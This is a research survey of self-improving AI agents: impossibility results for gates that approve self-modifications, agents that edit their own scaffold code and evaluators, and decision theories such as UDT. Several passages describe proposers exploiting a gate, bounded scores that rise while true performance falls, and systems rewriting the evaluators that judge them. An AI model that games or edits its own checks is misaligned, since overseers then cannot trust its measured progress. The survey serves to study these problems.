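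Either property is easy to get alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. If we know that a gate is sound, we also know that it rejects the candidate $q$ and that $q$ would have been an improvement.

A gate that requires a proof from true axioms, as the Gödel machine's does, is sound and therefore incomplete, and it misses infinitely many improvements. Let $q$ be a program that outputs 1, so that replacing $p$ with $q$ is an improvement exactly when $p$ does not output 1 on input 0. A program can list all the improvements that can be proved from a fixed set of axioms. If the list were complete, we could find out whether any given $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 by running $p$ while reading the list, until either $p$ output 1 or its replacement with $q$ appeared on the list. But no program can decide this for every $p$, so the list is incomplete. It must be missing infinitely many improvements,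 because we could add finitely many by hand.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs can score better than others. For a fixed $p$, it is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Moser and colleagues add a concrete candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They have written their three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but they don't claim new mathematical techniques. Their candidate is an extreme case of a familiar problem, in which whoever proposes the changes learns what the reviewer likes and supplies that instead of real improvements.

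### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Finding one good change might seem easier than judging all of them. A searcher reads $p$ and the code of a program that generates proposals, then either returns one of the proposals or reports that it found no improvement. We require only that any proposal it returns is an improvement, and that it returns one if at least one of the proposals is an improvement.

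Theorem 2 rules this out too. Suppose a generator first proposes a program $q$, and all its other proposals are $p$ itself. Program $q$ runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ is not an improvement on $p$. If it doesn't, then $q$ was the only improvement proposed, and the searcher missed it.

Random choices do not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 for any pair of programs. Because it always finishes, the number of coins it can flip for a given pair is limited, so an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of flips and give the majority answer. That answer would always be correct, so the program would be a gate that is never wrong, which Theorem 1 rules out.

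Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also tends to leak away, since every acceptance or rejection tells the proposer something about the gate. If the gate remembers earlier decisions, Theorem 1 applies to it separately in each state that its memory can be in. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because they concern only fully automatic procedures. (They don't show that the person would do any better.)

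All of this is about the worst case, so a gate can still work well on every change that actually comes up. Moser and colleagues do not claim that any existing system is broken.

### What time limits restore, and what they miss

The impossibility proofs depend on programs that may run for any length of time. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 only if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps. A searcher can take the first $B$ proposals, allow $T_E$ steps to generate each one and $T$ steps to run it, and return the first with a higher $J_T$ than $p$. With $T = 1{,}000$, $T_E = 500$ and $B = 20$, it simulates at most 31,000 steps, including the run of $p$. If the generator delivers all 20 proposals in time and any of them is an improvement, the searcher returns one. A candidate designed to run this searcher and do the opposite runs out of time, because the searcher takes more than $T$ steps.

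These guarantees cover only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that it can rise while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within $T$ steps. Program $p_i$ solves the first $i$ tasks immediately and gets the last $i$ wrong. On the tasks in between, it idles for $T+1$ steps and then answers correctly.

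| Program | Solved at once | Solved too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change turns two slow successes into one fast success and one failure. A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three changes, after which the agent solves half as many tasks as before. This happens even though no one tries to trick the gate and no program refers to itself.

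The damage is limited here because every task solved within the time limit also counts toward the true score. The true score therefore can't fall below the bounded one, and the next change the gate accepts after $p_3$ must bring the true score to at least 4. Other stand-ins for the true score, such as a language model's opinion, don't provide this floor. A longer time limit would also have exposed the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest a short limit for routine checks and an occasional test with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the timing of those tests.

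### When an agent outgrows its data

Even a gate that measures the right thing usually measures it on a limited number of examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change which rules they are able to learn. In one example, an agent learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. It may raise $d$ by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has.

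Polynomials of degree $d$ can label any $d+1$ different points in every possible way. The VC dimension of a class of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points it can label in every way. With 20 examples and degree 19, the agent can fit its data perfectly even if the labels came from coin flips, so it can't infer from a perfect fit how well it will do on new cases. Yet each increase in degree may have improved the fit, and with it the utility.

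A class of rules is learnable here if enough examples will very probably lead to a rule almost as good as the best in the class, wherever the data come from. Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if there is a bound on the capacity of all the rules, taken together, that the agent could reach by its own way of choosing changes. Limiting the capacity of each class separately isn't enough, because an agent that can switch to any single-rule class can fit anything, even though each of those classes has no capacity.

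The agent in this model changes itself only when it has a formal proof that the change raises its utility immediately. Such a proof does not protect against changes that make the agent learn badly later. The Gödel machine requires a stronger proof, because its utility covers the rest of its lifetime and would include that later harm, as far as its axioms capture it.

Under their remedy, a rule with two gates, a change must lower the error on a separate validation sample by at least a margin $\tau$, and it must keep the capacity of what the agent can reach within a cap $K(m)$, which depends on the number $m$ of training examples. For example, if measured errors are always within 0.02 of the true ones, any margin above 0.04 guarantees that the true error falls. In the polynomial example, the cap is a maximum degree.

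The rule assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and that the validation sample is independent of the changes it is used to judge. An agent that tries one change after another on the same sample weakens that independence. The theorem, though, is about guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. An agent without a cap may still learn well from the data it gets, but it can't count on this in advance.

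### Agents that edit their own files

Recent systems use tests instead of proofs. The agent is a language model with frozen weights plus a scaffold, the software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the scaffold from changes to the weights, such as training a model on data it has generated. The systems described here change only the scaffold, which consists of files, so they modify themselves by editing external memory. They also read their own source code from those files, so they don't need a quine.

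*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. This agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own Python code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but it can't change the model's weights or how the system maintains the archive and chooses parents.

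The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Useful edits included adding tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. The loose entry rule helped, because the score twice dropped below the parent's in the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and a rule requiring improvement at each step would have ended that line. Progress was worse when the researchers kept only the latest version, and it soon levelled off when they had the original agent make all the changes.

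Some new versions lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result still scored below the best closed systems of the time. The improvements are in files, so they also work with other models. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the original agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

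The method assumes that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the best scores their descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they found correlations of only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Their own system rates an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two offspring pass 7 and 8, its rating is 19/30, or 0.63. If another agent passes 6 and its only offspring passes 3, its rating is 9/20, or 0.45, so the system is more likely to build on the first agent even though that agent's own score is lower. Taking precautions against circularity, they found that these ratings correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63.

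Both systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks. After 800 test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine had reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time. A third system, SICA, got stuck when its prompts grew too long for the model's context window. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Some of this gain may come from fitting the benchmark, but the final agent also solved 40.1% of unseen tasks from a related set, compared with 34.8% for the original.

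The Huxley-Gödel Machine edits prompts, tools and control logic, and treats the weights as fixed hardware. A theorem links it to the original Gödel machine by showing that a search that knew the true long-run value of each line of descent could do what a Gödel machine would do. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's performance counts. Schmidhuber's machine has a single lifetime and every step of its search uses resources, so these assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard.

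### Editing the editor and the test

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure designed for coding turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this procedure into the agent's own code, so the agent can also rewrite how it comes up with changes. The weights, tasks, evaluation and (in the main experiments) choice of parents stayed fixed.

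On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. It also improved on other kinds of task. Its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 71%, though the initial zero is misleading because the original agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Its score for designing the rewards that train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, it reached 59% and 0.35, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant. The system with the editable procedure therefore did about as well without human customisation.

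Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents had become better at improving things in general. They took agents from the paper and robot runs, froze their procedures for making changes, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds the graders went from 0 to 63% accuracy, while the original procedure made no progress. Transferring only the procedure gave 62%, compared with 10% for transferring only the rest of the agent. But when the procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that started from scratch reached 61% and transferred agents reached 64%, which was again not a significant difference. The transferred skill seems to save time more than it raises final accuracy.

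Part of that skill was keeping records. Agents wrote code to track their scores and kept notes on what had worked, which later versions read. According to one note, a round of changes to the paper reviewer had over-corrected, so that it accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The agent responded by writing stricter criteria for rejection.

All these systems keep their tests fixed. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob argues that this limits improvement, because an agent can't get better than the test can detect. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore let the evaluators evolve too. Their system can edit the code for doing tasks, judging the results and making changes, but not the models' weights or the software that runs the search and calculates scores.

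The search runs in epochs, and the evaluator stays fixed within each one. At the end of an epoch, a challenger can replace the evaluator only by doing better on examples with known answers that come from outside the loop, such as proofs that people have graded. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, since they reflect a different standard. If the measured accuracies are within $\eta$ of the true ones, the winner's true accuracy is at most $2\eta$ below that of the best candidate.

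Iacob's team tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The best coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. The model without an evolved scaffold scored 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, so the edited files raised the score about as much as the additional reasoning did. On Polyglot, the gain over the fixed-evaluator search was smaller, at 71.7% compared with 69.9%.

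The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, and no human reviewer saw any of them. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the labelled papers. Similar rates are a good sign only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human ones, which the experiment did not establish.

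The proof-writing agents gained little. With a similar search budget, the best all-round agent only equalled the fixed-evaluator search. A longer search found one that averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed prover, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The difference disappeared when the researchers left their own grader off the panel, and the evolved prover earned full marks less often, on 48% of problems against 55%.

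## Decision theories for agents that know their own procedure

The systems in the previous section compare versions of an agent by running all of them. But an agent choosing an action will take only one of its options, so it has to work out what would happen if it took the others. Everitt and colleagues could leave this problem aside because the environment in their model returns a percept for any action. But if a deterministic agent knows its own code and its environment's code, that code already determines what it will do, so "if I did otherwise" describes something impossible.

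Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. The usual way to evaluate an action is to take the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes that action:

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and action})}{P(\text{action})}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0, as *Embedded Agency* points out.

### An agent that acts on proofs about itself

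Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a program in 2010 that can nevertheless evaluate actions it won't take. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the world is a program that calls the agent and returns a utility. Suppose the agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money:

```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

The agent has the text of both programs, `agent` and `world`. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = $a$, then world() = $u$". When the search ends, it takes the action with the highest utility it has found. Here it soon proves from the code of `world` alone that taking 5 yields a utility of 5 and taking 10 yields a utility of 10, so it returns 10.

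The premise "agent() = 5" is then false, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So "if agent() = 5, then world() = 1,000,000" is also true. The agent can't prove this statement. If it could, it would take the $5 note to get the million, and `world` would return 5, so the theory would have proved something false.

The agent also can't prove that taking 10 brings nothing. If it did, this and the proof that taking 10 brings 10 would together show that the agent doesn't take 10. It could then prove that taking 10 brings a million, and it would take 10 for that reason, so again the theory would have proved something false. This argument assumes that the theory is sound and that the search runs long enough to find the proof about the million.

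Vladimir Nesov concludes in *Controlling Constant Programs* that the options an agent rejects look consistent to it. They are inconsistent, but the agent can't prove which of its premises are false.

### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different search ruins this result. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that faces the same two notes and stops at the first proof that favours the $5:

```
agent:
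    search for a proof, with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10, that
        if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
        if agent() = 10 then world() = y
    if a proof with x > y turns up, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes $10 unless it can prove that $5 is better, which seems safe. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5. Let $P$ be the statement "if agent() = 5 then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then world() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

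1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. Then the search finds a proof with $x > y$, and the agent returns 5.
3. So world() = 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is true because its premise, agent() = 10, is false.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's theory can prove this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves $P$ itself, so the agent finds the proof and takes $5.

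Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and $P$ is true, so thinking longer would not help the agent. The agent goes wrong by treating "if agent() = 10 then world() = 0" as information about what would happen if it took the $10 note, when the statement is true only because the agent does not take it.

The example is a little unfair, because the agent needs a proof for only one of the two actions. An agent that searched proofs from shortest to longest and took the action favoured by the first complete proof would take the $10 here, since the legitimate proof is very short. But if `world` performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the legitimate proof has to follow that calculation and becomes long too, while a spurious proof can ignore it.

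cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built an agent that fails in this way. It receives a proof from a helper program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The helper looks only for a proof that the worse action is best and ignores all others. By the same use of Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent takes 5 instead of 10. Checking proofs for validity therefore doesn't protect the agent from a helper that chooses which valid proofs to pass on. The post warns that this could happen by accident, for instance if a helper looked first at the actions likely to have short proofs.

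### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to search for proofs in a safer order. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, list the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, look for a policy that provably leads to it. The agent adopts the first policy it finds. Adopting the policy makes the premise of the proof true, so if the theory is sound, the agent gets the outcome. No better outcome had such a proof, because the agent checked all the better ones first. However, the method needs an oracle that can determine whether a proof of any length exists, and it gives no guidance in a random environment, where no policy is sure to lead to a particular outcome.

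The method also fails when the agent asks about a program other than itself. If a program always returns Low, the method can prove that the program doesn't return Medium, so it can also prove that returning Medium would bring the best possible outcome. The search order prevents this error for the agent's own choices, but it doesn't define what "would have happened" means.

Another repair, raised in the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs*, is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A sound theory then can't prove in advance that the agent won't take an action, which blocks the spurious proofs. The drawback is that the rule works by keeping the agent from knowing what it will do. An agent that could edit its own code might also delete the rule, since the rule seems to make it act for no good reason.

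A more familiar idea is to make the agent slightly random, so that no action has probability zero. This avoids dividing by zero when the agent conditions on an action, but the resulting estimates can still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably damaged, so it expects going right to turn out very badly and keeps going left for that reason alone.

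If the agent tries each action now and then, and can't predict when it will experiment, it can learn what each action leads to. But it learns only the results of acting unexpectedly. *Embedded Agency* imagines a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. A rare random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it. But a guard who concluded that theft is profitable and made a habit of it would never be hired, because the employer would foresee the thefts from the code.

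*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) suggests that an agent settle on a policy early, before it has worked out too much about itself. After a short calculation, the agent chooses a rule for using the results of a longer one. This solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent occasionally experiments, but Demski calls it a "dirty trick" because nothing determines when the agent should choose. Its beliefs are still chaotic if it chooses too soon, and if it chooses too late it already knows what it was supposed to ignore.

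The method also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing the bridge is worth 10, but if the agent crosses only as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings 0. Then it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would bring 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing brings 0, and it stays put. Paul Christiano doubted this argument in the comments, and Demski agreed that it needed checking.

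The last repair is to hide the agent's code from it. If the agent treats its own output as a variable, it can run `world` with each possible action and see the result. This gives the right answer for the two notes, but it fails when the world contains another program that computes the same thing as the agent, as in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the problem in its original form, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and has left the box empty otherwise. As a program, adapted from Nesov's post, the problem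 looks like this:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `predictor` is a separate program, perhaps with different code, that returns the same number as `agent`. An agent that varies only its own output treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes. Slepnev's agent can prove that the two programs return the same number. It uses this to prove that taking only the opaque box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

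Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. It evaluates an action by varying the action and its effects while holding everything else fixed. If the million is there with probability $p$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, which is more for every $p$. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000.

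Experiments like the security guard's would mislead an agent here too. Suppose it normally takes one box but takes both at random 1% of the time. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so the agent gets $1,001,000 from each and learns to take both boxes regularly. It then usually gets $1,000. As cousin_it notes, the random choices would be informative only if every copy of the agent made them on the same occasions, and arranging that amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

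If the causal agent can edit its code before the predictor reads it, the prediction is an effect of the edit. The agent can expect $11,000 if it leaves its code alone and $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box. Causal decision theory therefore recommends that the agent replace it with a different decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein make the same argument about an agent that is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

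They also work out what the replacement would be. An agent that edits itself at noon on Monday has reason to make its new program take one box whenever the predictor reads its code after that moment. If the predictor copied the code on Sunday, the edit can't affect the prediction, so the new program will still take both boxes. Self-modification therefore doesn't give the agent a generally better decision theory, and anyone with a copy of its code from before the edit can exploit the agent.

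In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a blackmailer has an agent's original code and a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can disable the virus by paying $100 million, and the blackmailer will release the virus only if the original code pays in simulation. The agent could now edit itself so that it would never pay. The simulated agent faces the same choice about editing and will decide the same way, so making the edit would prevent the blackmail. But an agent using causal decision theory treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own. If it is sure that the simulation won't make the edit, it expects to be blackmailed anyway, so it leaves its code alone because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. It would pay up to $49 million to avoid the edit.

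An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates as well as what it causes. It takes one box, but it has a similar weakness. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't. Once the letter arrives, paying indicates that there is no scandal, so the agent pays. On average, an agent that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars, and an agent that refuses loses 0.6 million. Before any letter came, an evidential agent would also want to change its code so that it would refuse.

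Philosophers disagree about whether it counts against a decision theory that it does not endorse its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that the correct theory should endorse its own use, and report that some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency as rational. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting this defence. The defence is also of little use for agents that can edit themselves, because they can bind themselves, but only from the moment they get the chance.

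The dispute over Newcomb's problem has continued. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a version with an added bet on whether the predictor is wrong, in which a tentative choice undermines itself. If the agent leans towards one box, it expects to take one, and taking both boxes and betting against the predictor then looks better. Part of the question is settled for someone designing a program, because a causal agent that can foresee such problems and rewrite itself won't remain a causal agent, whatever is rational once the boxes are on the table.

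### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent has access to its own source code and a string of its memories and sensory data, and it compares what would follow from each output its program could return for that string. Every program that computes the same function would return the same output, so in Newcomb's problem the agent's choice also determines the prediction.

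Dai's original version, now called updateless decision theory (UDT) 1.0, chooses a response to each observation $o$ separately. Demski and colleagues write it as

$$\pi^*(o) = \underset{a\in A_o}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $A_o$ is the set of actions available after $o$, and argmax means the action that gives the highest value. The expectation uses the agent's prior beliefs $p$, before it has observed anything. An ordinary agent would calculate expected utility given both the action and the observation. According to LessWrong's page on *updateless decision theory*, version 1.0 simply drops the observation.

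Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, since paying would now only lose it $10. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 under the prior.

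The agent can still use evidence, because its policy can respond differently to different observations. In a variant from Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Suppose the predictor considers what the agent would do after those same tosses, and the agent estimates from them that heads has probability $h$. Paying is then worth $100(1-h) - 10h$ in expectation, so a UDT agent pays if $h$ is below 10/11 and refuses if it is higher.

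The drawback of this approach is clearest when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An agent following UDT sees both sums and still leaves the $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this irrational, since taking both boxes is guaranteed to bring $1,000 more. He thinks agents that take one box end up richer without having chosen better. UDT's defenders evaluate policies before the boxes appear, while Schwarz evaluates an action afterwards, and further calculations of expected utility cannot show which of these a decision theory should evaluate.

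### Making the definition run

The formula for UDT 1.0 looks circular, because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides. A program that called itself to find out what it will do would never finish, so Demski and colleagues resolve the circularity with a quine:

```
act(o):
    me = own source code, constructed as in a quine
    for each available action a:
        find the expected utility, given that
        the program me returns a on input o
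    return the action with the highest expected utility
```

The $\pi^*$ on the right of the formula is the agent's name for its own policy, and here that name is the text `me`. The program reasons about this text without running it. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program of this form exists.

A quine gives the agent a correct description of itself but no method for calculating the expectations. Dai left the calculation to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module, which must stay uncertain about what `me` returns to avoid the 0/0. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example to show that rewarding a module for avoiding false statements wouldn't make it a good guide. Suppose `world` returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the module is 99% sure that action 1 would bring 1 and that action 2 would bring 5. The agent then takes action 2. If the module's claims are statements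 of the form "if A, then B", both are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1.

### The red-green game

In 2010 Dai found that version 1.0 of updateless decision theory can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets the first press, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows the rules throughout, and when it makes its second choice, someone tells it that this is the second.

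That remark makes the two observations different, so UDT 1.0 optimises the two responses separately. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to its other instance pressing green, whatever it presses itself. Green is then worth $10q$ dollars and red $5(1-q)$, so red is better when

$$5(1-q) > 10q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With $q = 0.2$, pressing green has an expected value of $2 and pressing red $4. If both instances reason this way, both press red, as each thought the other probably would, and the agent gets $5 when it could have had $10.

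The result depends on the prior. If the agent expected its other instance to make the same choice with probability $c$, green would be worth $10c$ and red $5c$, so it would press green, but nothing in version 1.0 guarantees a prior like this. The agent would also press green if nobody told it which of the two choices it was making, because both choices would then be a single response to the same observation.

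Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\right)$$

In the game, the agent compares four policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it presses green both times. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the agent can do this calculation before it receives any input and then look up its response. The quine works as before. But the number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, there are more than a million policies.

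### When does an updateless agent leave itself alone?

An updateless agent already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, so it should have no need to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. In their model, the agent's observations include whatever it remembers, and some of its actions are self-modifying, meaning that they overwrite its responses to certain observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

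To find a policy's *effective policy*, replace a self-modifying action with its twin, write the responses that it would have forced directly into the policy, and repeat until no self-modifying actions are left. In the red-green game, suppose the agent has a version of the green button that also sets its second response to green:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Press green and set the second response to green | Press red |
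| Effective policy | Press green | Press green |

The two policies have the same outward behavior. Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which rules out endless loops of modifications and pairs of modifications whose order matters.

Theorem 1 needs only one further assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which states that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective policy. UDT 1.1 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove this, take any self-modifying policy $\pi_m$ and write $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$ for its effective policy. This contains no self-modifying actions, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

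$$\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_m) = \mathbb{E}_p(u\mid\pi^*=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m))$$

Since $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$ is one of the policies that UDT 1.1 compares, no self-modifying policy can beat all the others. One can still tie for best, so the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to modify itself, and whether it does depends on how it breaks ties.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. UDT 1.0 decides again at each observation, but it sometimes has good reason to modify itself. In the red-green game with $q = 0.2$, pressing the special green button is worth $10, and the best ordinary action is worth $4.

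Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses, considered alone, must also look at least as good to the agent as its own response to the same observation. The red-green agent violates this, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but each press of green looks worse than red. Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, its effective policy would be just as good overall and would give a harmless response at that point, so by Policy Coordination the harmless response would look at least as good as self-modifying. The weakness is that the agent trusts its decisions only because the theorem assumes they are good.

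### Trust without prediction

Theorem 3 has the agent reason about how it will decide. It uses five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
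- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: for any two observations there is a best pair of responses. If the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one from the best pair, whatever that is, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew the response.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose its responses by the rule of UDT 1.0.

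Suppose the agent has observed $o$ and considers an action that would force the response $b$ to a later observation $o'$. The proof compares this with leaving the later response open:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the action is worth the same as its harmless twin together with response $b$ at $o'$.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of a harmless action at $o$ and any response at $o'$.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least as much from its best harmless action if it supposes only that its response at $o'$ will be the one from the best pair.
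4. By Action Coordination, this is the response that looks best by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will give the response that looks best by itself, so this supposition adds nothing to what it believes.

So some harmless action at $o$ is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one. The agent never works out what its later response will be. In steps 3 to 5 it refers to that response only as "whichever one my rule selects". A chess player can likewise know that they will play the move that looks best at the time, without knowing which move that is. The theorem therefore meets the requirement of Vingean reflection, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

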